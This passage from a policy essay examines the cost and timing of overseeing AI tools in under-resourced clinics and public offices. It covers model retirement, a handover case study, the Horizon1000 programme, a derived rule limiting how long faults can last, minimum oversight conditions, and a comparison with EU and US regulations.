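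More routinely, suppliers retire old models because running them takes computers that newer models could use. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down text-davinci-003 the following January, little more than a year after releasing it, and advised developers to move to a newer model. Developers had about six months to switch, and their users may not have noticed the change.

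Like the updates described earlier, the new model may be better on average but worse at a clinic's particular task. Evidence also becomes outdated quickly. A trial that takes two years to plan, run and publish may have tested a model that its supplier has already retired.

An institution can compare the old and new models only during the notice period, because the old one is unavailable afterwards. It can run both on the same stored cases and have a clinician examine the answers that differ. If the models disagree on 30 of 300 cases, the clinician has to judge only those 30 to learn which model does better on this set. Without stored cases, the institution can only accept the replacement without this comparison or stop using the tool. It could avoid forced retirement by running a local copy of an open model, but it would have to arrange its own repairs.

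### A handover to an organisation with few engineers

Published accounts of handing over an AI system are scarce. One of the most detailed is *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025), by Abilov, Zhang and colleagues at the company Dataminr. They built two models for Insecurity Insight, an organisation that tracks violence affecting aid workers, schools, health care and food supplies. One model picks out relevant news articles in English, French and Arabic, and the other sorts them by subject. The organisation had few engineers and would not pay for new computers, so the models had to run on a small server it already used.

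The team first ran the new system beside the old one for two weeks and had a sample of 1,000 articles checked. The test showed that the cut-off Insecurity Insight had originally asked for would have caught 85% of relevant English articles but raised the number to review from 46 a week to 951. The partners chose a much stricter cut-off, at which about 90% of the flagged articles were relevant but the model caught only about 40% of the relevant ones. As in the Manila tuberculosis programme, the setting depended on how many cases people could check.

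Four months after the launch, staff were confirming 154 relevant articles a week, up from 43, for about three times as much reviewing. This was a clear benefit, but the food security model's score fell from 0.68 in earlier tests to 0.01 in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team found that reviewers had received unclear instructions and left many articles unlabelled, so the checking was partly at fault.

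In the last month of data, the relevance model's precision (the share of flagged articles that were relevant) fell in all three languages. In response, the team gave Insecurity Insight a procedure for monitoring the model and instructions for retraining it on newly labelled articles. Abilov and colleagues do not report whether anyone has used the procedure or the instructions.

This handover was better than most. It left behind a way to detect problems and a way to fix them, and staff label articles as part of their normal work. But they do not see the articles the model discards, so someone would have to read a random sample of those every so often to find any that were wrongly discarded. Tuberculosis screening has the same gap when it tests only the people the software flags.

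### What Horizon1000 has disclosed

Horizon1000's sponsors have a chance to plan from the start for their departure. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced the programme in January 2026, with $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the programme is due to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria after Rwanda.

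The launch reports describe the aims in some detail, including less paperwork and better use of health workers' time. They give no yearly running cost, no plan for checking accuracy in the clinics, and no date or conditions for handover. Adegoke notes that critics worry stretched health systems may struggle to pay for maintenance. Bill Gates said the $50 million was "just the beginning" and that Africans should have a free AI health adviser. If patients do not pay, a government or donor will have to pay every year.

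As of early December 2026, there were no known public figures on how many clinics had received tools or how well the tools worked there. That may only be because the programme is in its first year. It still has time to publish its plans, and the sponsors may have undisclosed arrangements with the governments.

Its structure carries a risk similar to the one Babyl's users faced. OpenAI is both a sponsor and a supplier of the technology, so a change in its strategy could remove the model and part of the money together. The Gates Foundation had supported Babyl too, with $2.2 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. Having a second model from another supplier, tested in advance on local cases, would reduce the dependence on OpenAI.

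Larger AI projects already depend on donor money. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund, said at the World Economic Forum that it had invested $170 million over four years in AI-based tuberculosis screening. Some of this screening takes place in refugee camps in Chad, where there are no radiologists. If the funding ended, a camp that could still run the software would have a strong reason to keep using it, even without a budget to maintain it, because nobody there could read the X-rays instead.

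### A small fee and a larger bill

After a donor leaves, a clinic may be able to afford the fee for using a language model, but paying people to check that the advice is still good costs much more. In the Kenyan trial, the fee came to about four US cents per patient, which would be $200 a year for a clinic with 5,000 patients.

The table estimates the yearly bill for such a clinic. All the figures except the fee are assumptions, chosen to show the proportions. A doctor earns $10 an hour and takes ten minutes to review a patient's record, and a data officer costs $10,000 a year. The supplier changes the model twice a year, and each time a doctor spends 25 hours checking its answers on stored cases.

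| Yearly cost per clinic | One clinic alone | Fifty clinics sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Model fee | $200 | $200 |
| Doctor's review of records | $2,000 (100 records a month) | $200 (10 a month from each clinic) |
| Data officer | $2,000 (one day a week) | $400 (two full-time officers for all fifty) |
| Travel to clinics | None | $100 |
| Testing new versions | $500 | $10 |
| Total | $4,700 | $910 |

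If the clinic works alone, the fee is about 4% of its bill. If the supplier gave the model away, the clinic would still need $4,500 a year, or 90 cents per patient. Sharing the work reduces the cost of oversight to $710, or 14 cents per patient, which is still more than three times the fee. The shared service reviews fewer records from each clinic, so it would be slower to find a fault that affects only one clinic.

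The estimate leaves out electricity, internet access, computers and nurses' time. It also leaves out laboratory tests, which a tool for detecting tuberculosis would need and which could cost more than everything in the table. Higher wages would widen the gap between the fee and the cost of oversight, while a higher fee would narrow it. A clinic that relies on one supplier has little power to refuse a fee increase.

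Even so, a programme the size of Horizon1000 could probably afford good oversight while it lasts. At $910 per clinic, overseeing 1,000 clinics would cost $910,000 a year, and three years would take about 5% of the programme's $50 million. If every clinic worked alone, three years would cost $14.1 million, or 28%. Paying for oversight would be harder in 2029, when a health ministry would have to find nearly a million dollars a year, mostly for staff whose work patients never see.

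## How much oversight capacity a deployment needs

Oversight is worth paying for only if it finds faults soon enough to matter. The rule below sets a time limit for finding them, based on how much good the tool does when it works and how much harm it does when it fails. The rule is newly derived from simple arithmetic, the examples use assumed numbers, and nobody has tested it on a real deployment.

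### A limit on how long a fault can last

Let b be the number of errors per case that a working tool avoids, and h the number that a faulty tool adds, both compared with the care the clinic would give without the tool. Let T be the usual time from the correction of one serious fault to the start of the next.

Suppose a clinic sees n patients a month. While the tool works, it avoids n × b × T errors. Then a fault begins, and the tool adds n × h errors every month until someone has noticed the fault and either corrected it or switched the tool off. The tool does more good than harm if

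n × b × T > n × h × (detection delay + repair time)

The number of patients appears on both sides and cancels out. Dividing by h leaves

detection delay + repair time < T × b / h

Suppose the tool works well for 24 months before each serious fault, avoiding 3 errors per 1,000 cases when it works and adding 12 when it is faulty. The limit on faulty operation is then 24 × 3 / 12, or 6 months. A clinic with 5,000 patients a year would avoid 30 errors in the two good years and then add five a month, so six months of faulty output would cancel the benefit.

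At this limit, the clinic only breaks even. If faults last half as long, it still loses half of the benefit.

The lone clinic in the tuberculosis example needed about eight months to detect a fall in accuracy. In that time, the faulty tool would add 40 errors, ten more than it had avoided. With a running chart of missed cases, the clinic would detect the fall in six months on average, so the added errors would equal the 30 avoided before anyone had corrected the fault. Fifty clinics that pooled their results could find a shared fault within a week. If the correction took another week, each clinic would have two or three extra errors, compared with the 30 avoided.

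For simplicity, the rule assumes that b, h and T stay the same from one fault to the next, that someone finds every fault eventually, and that a correction restores the tool completely. It counts all errors as equally serious and ignores false alarms and the cost of oversight. It also adds up errors across all patients, so a tool could satisfy the rule while harming one group, such as people with old lung scars.

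### Why small faults can do the most damage

The comparison with the tuberculosis clinic is rough because the harm a fault does affects how long it takes to find. If the nurse alone would catch only 50% of cases, software that falls from catching 90% to 80% does no net harm. Such a fault reduces the benefit, but the rule doesn't limit how long it may last. A fault bad enough to make the software worse than the nurse would be noticed much sooner.

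A different example keeps the two consistent. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 consultations contain a serious error without an AI tool, and 47 do with a working advice tool. A doctor checks 100 records a month for a clinic on its own, or 500 a month for fifty clinics that share the service, as in the yearly cost calculated above. The detection times use the same sample-size formula as the tuberculosis example, and T is again 24 months.

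| Errors a faulty tool adds per 1,000 cases | Records needed to detect the fault | One clinic alone | Fifty clinics, shared fault | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 80 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 12 | 1,350 | 13.5 months | 2.7 months | 6 months |
| 30 | 305 | 3.1 months | 18 days | 2.4 months |
| 60 | 94 | 4 weeks | 6 days | 5 weeks |

The lone clinic stays within the limit only for the largest fault, and only if it stops the tool within about a week of detecting that fault. It does worst with the smallest fault. Smaller faults can do more total damage because the number of records needed to find a fault grows much faster than the harm per case shrinks. Real detection times would probably be longer, since the doctors who rated Penda's records often disagreed about what counted as an error.

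The shared service passes every row, but only for faults that all fifty clinics share. It reviews ten records a month from each clinic, so record review would take over 11 years to find a fault that added 12 errors per 1,000 cases at only one clinic. A network therefore also needs checks such as visits, stored test cases and simple counts of what each clinic's tool produces, which can find local faults without depending on rare outcomes.

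### Changing the inputs

The limit depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. The table's range for b comes from the Kenyan trial's estimate of treatment failures avoided and its margin of error. A treatment failure is not the same as an error, so the range only illustrates how much the limit can change.

| Situation | T in months | b per 1,000 | h per 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
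| Original example | 24 | 3 | 12 | 6 months |
| Faults twice as often | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 months |
| Best estimate from the Kenyan trial | 24 | 5 | 12 | 10 months |
| Most favourable end of its range | 24 | 13 | 12 | 26 months |
| Least favourable end of its range | 24 | −1 | 12 | None: the tool does harm even when it works |
| Milder faults | 24 | 3 | 3 | 24 months |
| Each added error does four times as much harm | 24 | 3 | 48 | 6 weeks |

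We found no published estimate of T or h for AI in weak institutions. A new tool has no fault record yet, and a clinic that has never checked for faults cannot treat the lack of recorded faults as evidence that they are rare.

An institution that has checked properly and found no fault can estimate a lower bound for T. If faults occur at random, a fault-free period gives about 95% confidence that T is at least a third of that period. Two fault-free years at one clinic therefore support a T of at least eight months, and the limit in the original example falls from six months to two.

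A network learns about local faults much faster. Fifty clinics that go a year without a local fault have 600 clinic-months of experience, which supports a T of at least 200 months. But all fifty run the same model, so for shared faults they have only 12 months of experience, which supports a T of four months and a limit of one month. Adding clinics does not increase that experience, and the network has to keep looking for shared faults however good its record is.

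The harm a fault could do is harder to bound, because it depends on faults that haven't happened yet. The review of 1,469 Penda records gives some idea of the scale. Harmful AI advice reached the final notes in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations, and a risk was removed from the officer's notes in about 80. If one harmful recommendation counts the same as one removed risk, the net benefit was 34 per 1,000. Doubling the rate of harmful advice would have made the net effect harmful, even though most of the tool's advice would still have been sound.

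An institution that cannot estimate h can use the rule to calculate the largest h it could tolerate, which is T × b divided by the time a fault would last. If T is 24 months, b is 3 and faults last eight months, the largest tolerable h is 9 extra errors per 1,000 cases. The institution then has to judge whether a plausible fault could be worse than that. A fault in a tool that suggests drug doses easily could be, but a fault in a tool that drafts appointment reminders probably could not, because a bad reminder seldom hurts anyone.

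### Six minimum conditions

An institution can rarely measure all three quantities, so it needs a list of arrangements that limit how long faults last. Each arrangement below addresses a past failure of a pump, a hospital tool or a public office.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | What it does in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A local baseline | The tool never suited this place, as with arsenic in the wells | Checks that b is above zero |
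| A regular sample of confirmed outcomes | Accuracy falls and nobody notices | Shortens the detection delay |
| A named person with the power to stop the system | Staff know of a fault but the system keeps running, as in Michigan | Shortens the repair time |
| A fallback that staff practise | The clinic keeps a bad tool because it can't work without one | Makes it possible to stop, and lowers the cost of stopping |
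| Notice of model changes | An update makes an old cut-off wrong | Tells the clinic when to test |
| Funding beyond the project | The checks end when the donor leaves | Keeps the detection delay from growing |

The institution has to measure the baseline before patients depend on the tool. If the tool was never good enough, T and the limit are both zero. A supplier's figures from another country are not enough to show that it will be good enough locally, as the Scottish breast-screening service would have found if it had used the preset cut-off.

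The sample has to include cases the tool passed as normal, because its misses are among them. It should also be large enough to detect a fault within the time limit. A clinic with a six-month limit that would need 13 months to detect a fault isn't checking enough cases, even if it checks some every month.

The power to switch a tool off matters because it ends the harm at once. In the rule, repair time runs only until the faulty output stops reaching patients, so if a nurse can switch the tool off the same day, the repair time is one day, even if the supplier takes three months to correct the model. Whoever has this authority also needs protection. A nurse should not lose her job for stopping a minister's favourite project on weak evidence, even if she turns out to be wrong.

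Staff also need to practise the fallback, because a written plan may refer to paper forms that ran out last year. They should be told about a change while the old version is still available for comparison. The yearly bill above came to $910 per clinic with shared oversight and $4,700 without it. If the tool avoids 15 errors a year at such a clinic, that is about $61 or $313 per error avoided, before subtracting any errors it adds. At the higher figure, a health ministry may well have better uses for the money.

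Meeting all six conditions doesn't help patients if nobody acts on a correct warning. In Think Global Health, a doctor who ran the obstetrics department of a rural Cambodian hospital describes a woman who was bleeding internally after giving birth. A midwife tried for more than two hours to stop the bleeding before calling for help. The midwife had never had clear instructions about when to escalate. Staff already knew something was wrong, so a tool that flagged the patient would have added little. The doctor argues that AI needs reliable infrastructure, trained staff with protected time, and working lines of responsibility, and that without all three "the tool runs but does not function." In such a case b would be close to zero, and no amount of monitoring would make the tool worth having.

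### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting some of these conditions into law. The Act applies them to systems it classes as high-risk, including many tools that assess pupils or decide claims for public benefits, and most AI medical devices that need outside certification.

*Article 14* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak standard, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong suggestions. The article doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, which is the evidence Ben Green wanted.

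The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of institutions that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

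The duty to suspend does little when a system fails without obvious signs, because an institution that never checks accuracy may never have a reason to suspect a risk. The minimum period for keeping logs could also be too short. A clinic that takes eight months to detect a fault might by then have deleted the records from when the fault began, although the article requires a longer period where the system's purpose warrants it.

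Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as education and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefit office that installs a tool today could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply. It is unclear which updates to a hosted model would count as a significant design change.

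One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management for suppliers, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Under the same regulation, institutions no longer have to make sure that staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers made this change partly because they thought the stricter duty too heavy for small organisations, whose staff are often those who most need the training.

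In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems or stop using them, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table compares both sets of rules with the six conditions.

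| Condition | EU, Articles 14 and 26 | US federal agencies, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Local baseline | Not required of the user | Testing before use that reflects real conditions |
| Confirmed outcomes | Monitoring, as the supplier's instructions specify | Monitoring and periodic human review where feasible |
| Person who can stop it | Yes | Human oversight, and a fail-safe where practicable |
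| Practised fallback | A safe stop, but no practice for staff | Not required |
| Notice of model changes | Not in these articles | Monitoring must be able to detect changes |
| Continuing funds | "Necessary support", with no budget | An analysis of costs, with no budget |

The American rules require more testing, but large agencies have had trouble meeting them. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on all 90 of its high-impact systems in use and withdrew four others. NASA had one such system, and its monitoring plan and independent review were still unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, so those duties no longer applied to them. Several departments, including Health and Human Services and Homeland Security, had published no update when FedScoop reported on them. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals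 the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) found that Homeland Security still fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

Classification is a weak point because each agency decides whether the rules apply to its own systems, and must do the extra work if they do. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact systems. Its inspector general later told it to classify such uses better and to set up an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In August the government's personnel office advised agencies that some AI used in evaluating job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports. These judgements may be right in particular cases, but an agency without AI staff will find them hardest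 to make and has the most reason to decide that a system is exempt.

The memorandum doesn't cover state unemployment offices, school districts or private rural hospitals. Hospitals are also about to lose some of the information they get from suppliers. Since January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including how well it performs and how it will be maintained and monitored, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The federal health IT office (ONC) dropped this requirement in October 2026 as part of a rule that also removes many older technical criteria. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of it takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027,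 according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in a contract. A large hospital system probably has the bargaining power to get them, but a 25-bed hospital may not, and it is also less able to produce its own figures.

World Health Organization guidance covers more of these countries, but it isn't legally binding. The WHO advises programmes that use tuberculosis software to set their own cut-offs, which amounts to asking for a local baseline. Its 2024 guidance on large general-purpose models in health recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release. That would suit a clinic with one nurse better than the European approach, because the audit doesn't depend on her. A health ministry would still need the money and staff to commission it.

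A large hospital with an AI committee could meet most of these rules now, but a small office or clinic could probably meet only the paperwork requirements. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams preparing for Article 26 tend to produce an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. Article 26 lets institutions organise their own resources, so a small one might comply through an outside team, as long as someone had real authority to stop the system.

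### The cost of waiting

The main objection to minimum conditions is that people are ill now. A patient at a health post with one nurse may get poor care or none, and will not be helped by a tool that arrives in five years with a monitoring plan. Clinics also do not measure how often the nurse is wrong, so requiring them to measure the software's errors looks like a double standard. If a tool is better than the nurse when it arrives, each month of delay harms patients, and nobody will record that harm.

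This objection is strongest where existing care is worst. In a refugee camp with no radiologist, even mediocre X-ray software might be much better than no reading. The rule accounts for this because, when the alternative is worse, a working tool avoids more errors and a faulty one adds fewer. Swapping the values in the original example, so that b is 12 and h is 3, would raise the limit from six months to eight years.

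But the argument assumes a benefit that studies have not always found. In Nigeria, the physicians who examined the patients saw little or no improvement from AI advice, and in Kenya the trial's results did not rule out a small harm. If b is close to zero, waiting does little harm. The money and staff time spent on the tool could also usually have gone to something else, such as sputum tests, a second nurse or transport to a hospital. And a software update can spread a mistake to a thousand clinics, which one nurse can't do, so there is some reason to watch software more closely.

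The cost of waiting also depends on what would happen in the meantime. Suppose a clinic with a suitable tool starts at once, without any checks, and that faults begin at random, after 24 months on average. Using the tool does more expected good than harm only while the chance that it is already faulty stays below

b / (b + h)

In the original example, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%, and the chance passes it after a little more than five months. Over a full year without checks, the clinic would on average avoid about 12 errors and add about 13, so starting a year before the checks are ready would gain nothing. With b at 12 and h at 3, the threshold is 80%, and the clinic could continue without checks for more than three years.

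Maternity care in Cambodia is a comparison from outside AI. In 2007 the government began paying midwives for births in public health facilities, and the number of such births tripled within five years. The same doctor points out in Think Global Health that care for complications did not improve as quickly. The share of women in the national audits of maternal deaths who had given birth in a facility rose from 55.3% in 2010 to 81.6% in 2017. The doctor takes this as a sign that the quality of emergency care had become the main problem.

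The same figures also support moving early. Reported deaths fell from 176 to 59, so the number of women who died after giving birth in a facility fell from about 97 to about 48. Their share of reported deaths rose, but it would have risen anyway as more women gave birth in facilities. Many other things changed in those years, so the audits cannot show what caused the fall, but they give no evidence that Cambodia should have kept women out of its clinics until emergency care was ready.

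The history of Bangladesh's wells supports a similar conclusion. Pond water was killing small children, so postponing the wells until the country could test for every contaminant might have cost many lives. The most avoidable delay came later. Nobody had arranged to find out whether the well water was harming anyone, and six years passed between the first known patients and the first arsenic test inside the country.

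The objection is therefore a good argument against demanding complete oversight before any use, but not against requiring a baseline test, an off switch and a date by which checking must begin, because these delay a good tool by only weeks or months.

### Four ways to proceed

An institution that cannot meet the conditions alone can refuse the tool, get oversight from outside, limit the tool to safer tasks, or introduce it in stages.

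Outside oversight is the best choice where a network, hub or ministry team already exists, because pooling brings detection of shared faults within the limit. The clinic still needs someone who can stop the tool. Outside oversight fails if the team's funding ends, so the agreement should state that the tool switches off, or falls back to safer tasks, when the checks lapse.

Limiting the tool to tasks that staff can check lowers h and shortens the detection delay. A nurse can correct dictated notes, translated leaflets or a stock list on the spot. She should still read the notes carefully, because a wrong dose in a record can do as much harm as one in a recommendation. However, these tasks may bring smaller benefits than diagnosis would, and they don't meet a clinic's need for a radiologist.

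Staging a rollout works well when checking capacity is scarce. Suppose the shared service can review 500 records a month, and the tool has a fault that adds 12 errors per 1,000 cases from the first day at every clinic that uses it. Detecting the fault takes 2.7 months however many clinics use the tool. Patients suffer about 675 extra errors before then if all fifty clinics use it, and about 135 if only ten do. With ten clinics, the service can also review 50 records a month at each one instead of ten.

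Staging the rollout makes the other forty clinics wait. If the tool is good, their patients will experience about 135 errors that it would have prevented. If the tool is bad, staging prevents 540 errors, so it reduces expected errors when the chance of a bad tool is above 20%, the same threshold as before. A good baseline test can bring that chance well below 20%, and then a fast rollout with checks in place is the better choice.

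Each stage of a deployment needs an end point. The American memorandum exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration. That is reasonable for learning about a tool, but an agency could keep renewing its pilot to stay exempt. Donors could set the conditions for moving to the next stage. The Cambodian doctor wants them to tie money for AI pilots to evidence that a hospital has rules for escalating emergencies, orderly handovers between staff and reviews of near misses. A hospital can meet these conditions before it has any data staff, and they would help its patients even if it never got the AI. The weakest hospitals could fail this test and get nothing, so donors should also pay for the preparation.

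Refusing a tool makes sense when the baseline test finds no benefit, when nobody on site is allowed to switch the tool off, or when a plausible fault could do serious harm for longer than the limit and no outside body will check for it. A clinic that refuses a diagnostic tool for one of these reasons can still accept the dictation software and ask the donor to spend the difference on laboratory tests.
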